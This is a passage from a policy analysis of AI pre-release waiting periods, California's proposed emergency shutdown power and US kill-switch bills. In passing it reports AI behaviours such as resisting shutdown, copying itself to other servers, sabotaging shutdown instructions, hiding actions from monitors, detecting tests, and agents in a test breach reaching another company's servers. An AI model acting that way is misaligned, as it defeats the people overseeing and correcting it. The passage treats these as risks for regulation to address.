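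The paper proposes two kinds of control. The first is the continuous verification that the Governor of California announced, in which independent testers check models against state standards from training onwards. The second is an emergency power that would let state officials order a company to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model.

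According to UA.News, such an order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

The developer would have the first chance to contain the problem. CalMatters reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to act. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds cases where a company is unable to act. Companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, including ways to stop training runs and disable autonomous agents. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to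 other servers.

Unlike the Commission's power to withdraw a model, an emergency order could apply to a model long before its release, because the procedures cover training. But the order would be a poor tool for routine delay because it is meant for emergencies. Suppose a new model gives slightly alarming answers about biology and its developer wants to launch in a week. Another three weeks of testing might be sensible, but officials would struggle to call those answers compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

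Continuous verification could delay a release, depending on how legislators write the requirement. If a developer may not release a model until its verifier has finished, it faces a waiting period of uncertain length, but if the verifier only reports what it finds, the developer can release the model during testing. Neither the governor's announcement nor the press accounts mention a fixed wait.

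Part of the paper revives the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and adds an official who can order the shutdown.

The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". CalMatters reported that Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation, but the company did not mention the shutdown power in the statement CalMatters quoted.

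### Bills in Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill comes closest to a federal barrier before release. It would require Department of Energy testing before deployment, so the length of the delay would depend on how quickly the department worked.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would apply much later in a model's life. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the triggers include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Officials could begin by having a company disable one capability or cut the system's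 computing power.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill could rarely delay a first release. It covers a system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A model that has never been on sale would fail the revenue test. Officials might avoid this problem by treating a new model as a version of an older product, but the test looks designed for established services.

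The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI had disclosed its role in that attack two days earlier. The bill counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test that used an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers, but a clearer definition would be better than relying on that argument.

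A developer that defied a federal emergency order could owe $20 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. A company could not easily treat the federal penalty as a cost of doing business.

Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on third-party audits, but it does not mention shutdown orders. California might therefore keep an emergency power but lose the compulsory audits that would help officials decide when to use it. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 and is drafting another on testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states go further than the federal rules.

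### Waiting periods in other fields

American law already requires companies in other industries to notify the government and wait. The waiting period is 30 days for a merger and 90 days for a new chemical. Medical device makers can often get a new device cleared by comparing it with one already on the market.

What happens when a regulator doesn't respond matters more than how long the wait is. Merging companies can complete their deal when the waiting period ends unless the government acts, but a medical device that needs clearance can't be sold until the regulator grants it. Overworked regulators therefore let some bad mergers through and keep some good devices from patients.

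A new and understaffed AI agency such as DIGIT would be better suited to a rule that lets developers release a model unless it objects within 30 days than to one that requires its approval. If approval were required, a single resignation could hold up the whole industry, and tired officials would be tempted to approve models they had not examined. Understaffing could also make the 30-day wait pointless, but that would be a smaller mistake than unintentionally blocking releases. The public might still wrongly assume that a released model had passed a review.

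A law could combine the two defaults by making release lawful after 30 days unless officials gave a written reason for more time, such as a missing test or a safeguard the company had promised but not built. The extension would need a limit, because an agency that could extend the wait indefinitely could block the release.

The medical-device model is attractive because developers release so many versions. A model that differs little from one officials have already examined could go through quickly, leaving them more time to examine newly trained models. But similarity is a weaker guide to safety for AI than for a surgical clamp. As Mythos showed, a model can gain a dangerous ability without any change its developer would call a new purpose. Small differences also add up, so if a company compares each version only with the last one, the tenth may have little in common with the version officials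 tested.

### The record of delayed releases in Europe

The drawback of any delay is that people get a useful product later. The best evidence on delays comes from GovAI, which collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compared each model's release dates in the EU and the UK with its release date in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

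Of the 375 releases, companies delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK. The total of 68 cases seems to count a model twice if it was affected in both places, since the two percentages add up to about 68 releases. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these cases mainly to regulation, especially data-protection rules on training models with personal data, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

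GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) notes that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later. The finding therefore suggests only that a duty to notify did not by itself keep companies out of Europe in its first months.

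The study has other limits. It has not been formally peer reviewed. Companies seldom fully explain a late launch, and those that do have some reason to blame a regulator rather than an unfinished product. Because the study uses the United States as its baseline, it would miss a delay if a company postponed its launch everywhere to satisfy European rules. It also gives a minor model that never reached Europe the same weight as a flagship.

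The percentages measure how often companies delayed a model, not how much Europeans lost. Only one EU delay affected the model then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of test performance. Claude 3 Opus reached European users of Anthropic's website 71 days late, but developers in Europe could build products with it from the first day. About 26% of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU, which accounts for much of the problem. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late in either market.

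The EU and the UK have similar data-protection laws, yet companies held back more models in the EU. GovAI thinks this was probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, uncertainty about the rules was a large part of why companies held models back. A fixed waiting period avoids some of that uncertainty because companies can plan launches around its end date. Allowing officials to extend the wait on vague grounds would bring the uncertainty back.

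Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules. That seems fair even if the AI Act turns out to be harmless, because a compulsory wait would apply to every covered release, not just one in nine.

### Thirty or ninety days against a seven-week lead

Epoch AI found that the top model stays in the lead for a median of about 49 days. A 30-day wait is about three-fifths of that time, and a 90-day wait is nearly twice as long.

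If only one jurisdiction imposes a delay, customers there can fall behind those elsewhere. For simplicity, the table assumes that a new leading model appears every 49 days and that developers begin the waiting period only when their model is ready to launch.

| Wait in one jurisdiction | When people there get a new leader | Their position during each 49 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 days before a rival overtakes it elsewhere | One model behind for 30 days, then level for 19 |
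| 90 days | 41 days after a rival has overtaken it elsewhere | Two models behind for 41 days, then one behind for 8 |

Being one model behind may matter little, since the best model in June is often only slightly better than the best in May. A hospital using last month's best model to draft letters would hardly notice. The delay could matter more in cybersecurity, where attackers elsewhere may have the newer model while local defenders are still waiting for it. An exemption for trusted defenders would help, and Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos shows that a company can give them a model before the public gets it.

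If every leading developer had to wait 30 days everywhere, each model would arrive 30 days later but would still lead for about seven weeks. The companies' concern about losing the race is therefore strongest when the rule doesn't cover some of their main competitors. Even if it covered all of them, customers would still get each improvement a month late.

Most of these drawbacks also depend on when the waiting period starts. The company in the earlier example finished its risk assessment on 2 January 2027 and planned to release its model on 1 June. If it had filed the assessment immediately, a 90-day wait would have ended on 2 April without delaying the release. If it had planned to release the model on 13 February instead, a 30-day wait would still have caused no delay, but a 90-day wait would have pushed the release back by 48 days.

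If the review period starts early, the model may change after the company files. If engineers train it for another five months, officials will have examined a version that customers never use. The law would have to restart the review period after a large enough change, and developers and officials would then argue about what was large enough, as they already can about what counts as a "substantially modified" model under the state laws.

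### What officials could learn in that time

Thirty days is enough for some useful work. An official could read the company's full risk assessment and check that it covered every danger named in the company's framework. A technical team could run a prepared set of tests to see whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The team could also try to break the safeguards, much as David Rein of METR did with Anthropic's monitoring systems over three weeks.

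The British and US governments have tested AI models without needing a compulsory waiting period, because the companies cooperated. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of the institute's tests, which began in November 2023. A US federal agency, apparently CAISI, has reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to the newsletter AI Central.

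A waiting period would achieve much less if regulators had no right to test the model. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos more than three months before the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing a version of it. A 90-day wait that began with the offer could have expired before EU officials knew what the model could do. The law would need to require access from the first day, on terms the developer and the regulator had already agreed.

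Workload is another constraint. The four companies in GovAI's study averaged about 47 releases a year. An agency that received that many would have about four models under review at any time with a 30-day wait, and about 12 with a 90-day wait. Many of those releases were too small to count as frontier models, so the real number should be lower, though companies now release models faster than they did in 2018. A longer wait gives officials more time for each model, but they can't do more testing in a year without more staff.

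Some dangers would not show up in either review period. Models can often detect when they are being tested, and testers cannot try every tool that customers will connect to a model. Officials who find no dangers in 90 days therefore cannot rule them out.

A delay before release also doesn't reduce the risk from a model that staff are already using. It could even increase that risk slightly, by giving the company another one to three months when only its own engineers can use its best model. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three intrusions all happened during tests, and no waiting period would have prevented them. Someone mainly worried about such incidents should prefer California's proposal for verification during training and development.

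### Releases that nobody can reverse

The case for delaying a release is strongest when the developer plans to publish the model's weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers, officials who discover a danger after release can have the model restricted within hours, at least in the EU. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, even if ordered to. According to Al Bayan, California's paper acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable.

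For a hosted model, a power to intervene quickly after release can provide much of the protection of a waiting period, with less burden on customers. It cannot undo harm from the first hours, such as instructions that somebody has already copied, but it can stop the harm from growing. For open weights, officials can act only before release.

Some developers already voluntarily wait between offering a hosted model and publishing its weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. A law could let a company offer the hosted version immediately but make it wait 30 days before publishing the weights. Officials would then see how people used the model while the company could still switch it off.

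Even this narrow rule has a serious weakness, because it delays only the developers who obey it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, many people gained a capable reasoning model that no American laboratory could withhold. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that such a substitute shortens any advantage a country gets from holding a model back, by an amount that depends on the user. A well-funded group that can run a large model on its own servers may switch at once, while a less skilled one may have to wait for a smaller version.

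A 30-day wait would gain the most time when a model can do something that no freely available model can. A month of testing is also most likely to change someone's mind about releasing such a model. If a model only matches what people can already download, the delay would protect almost nobody, and a sensible law would let officials end it early.
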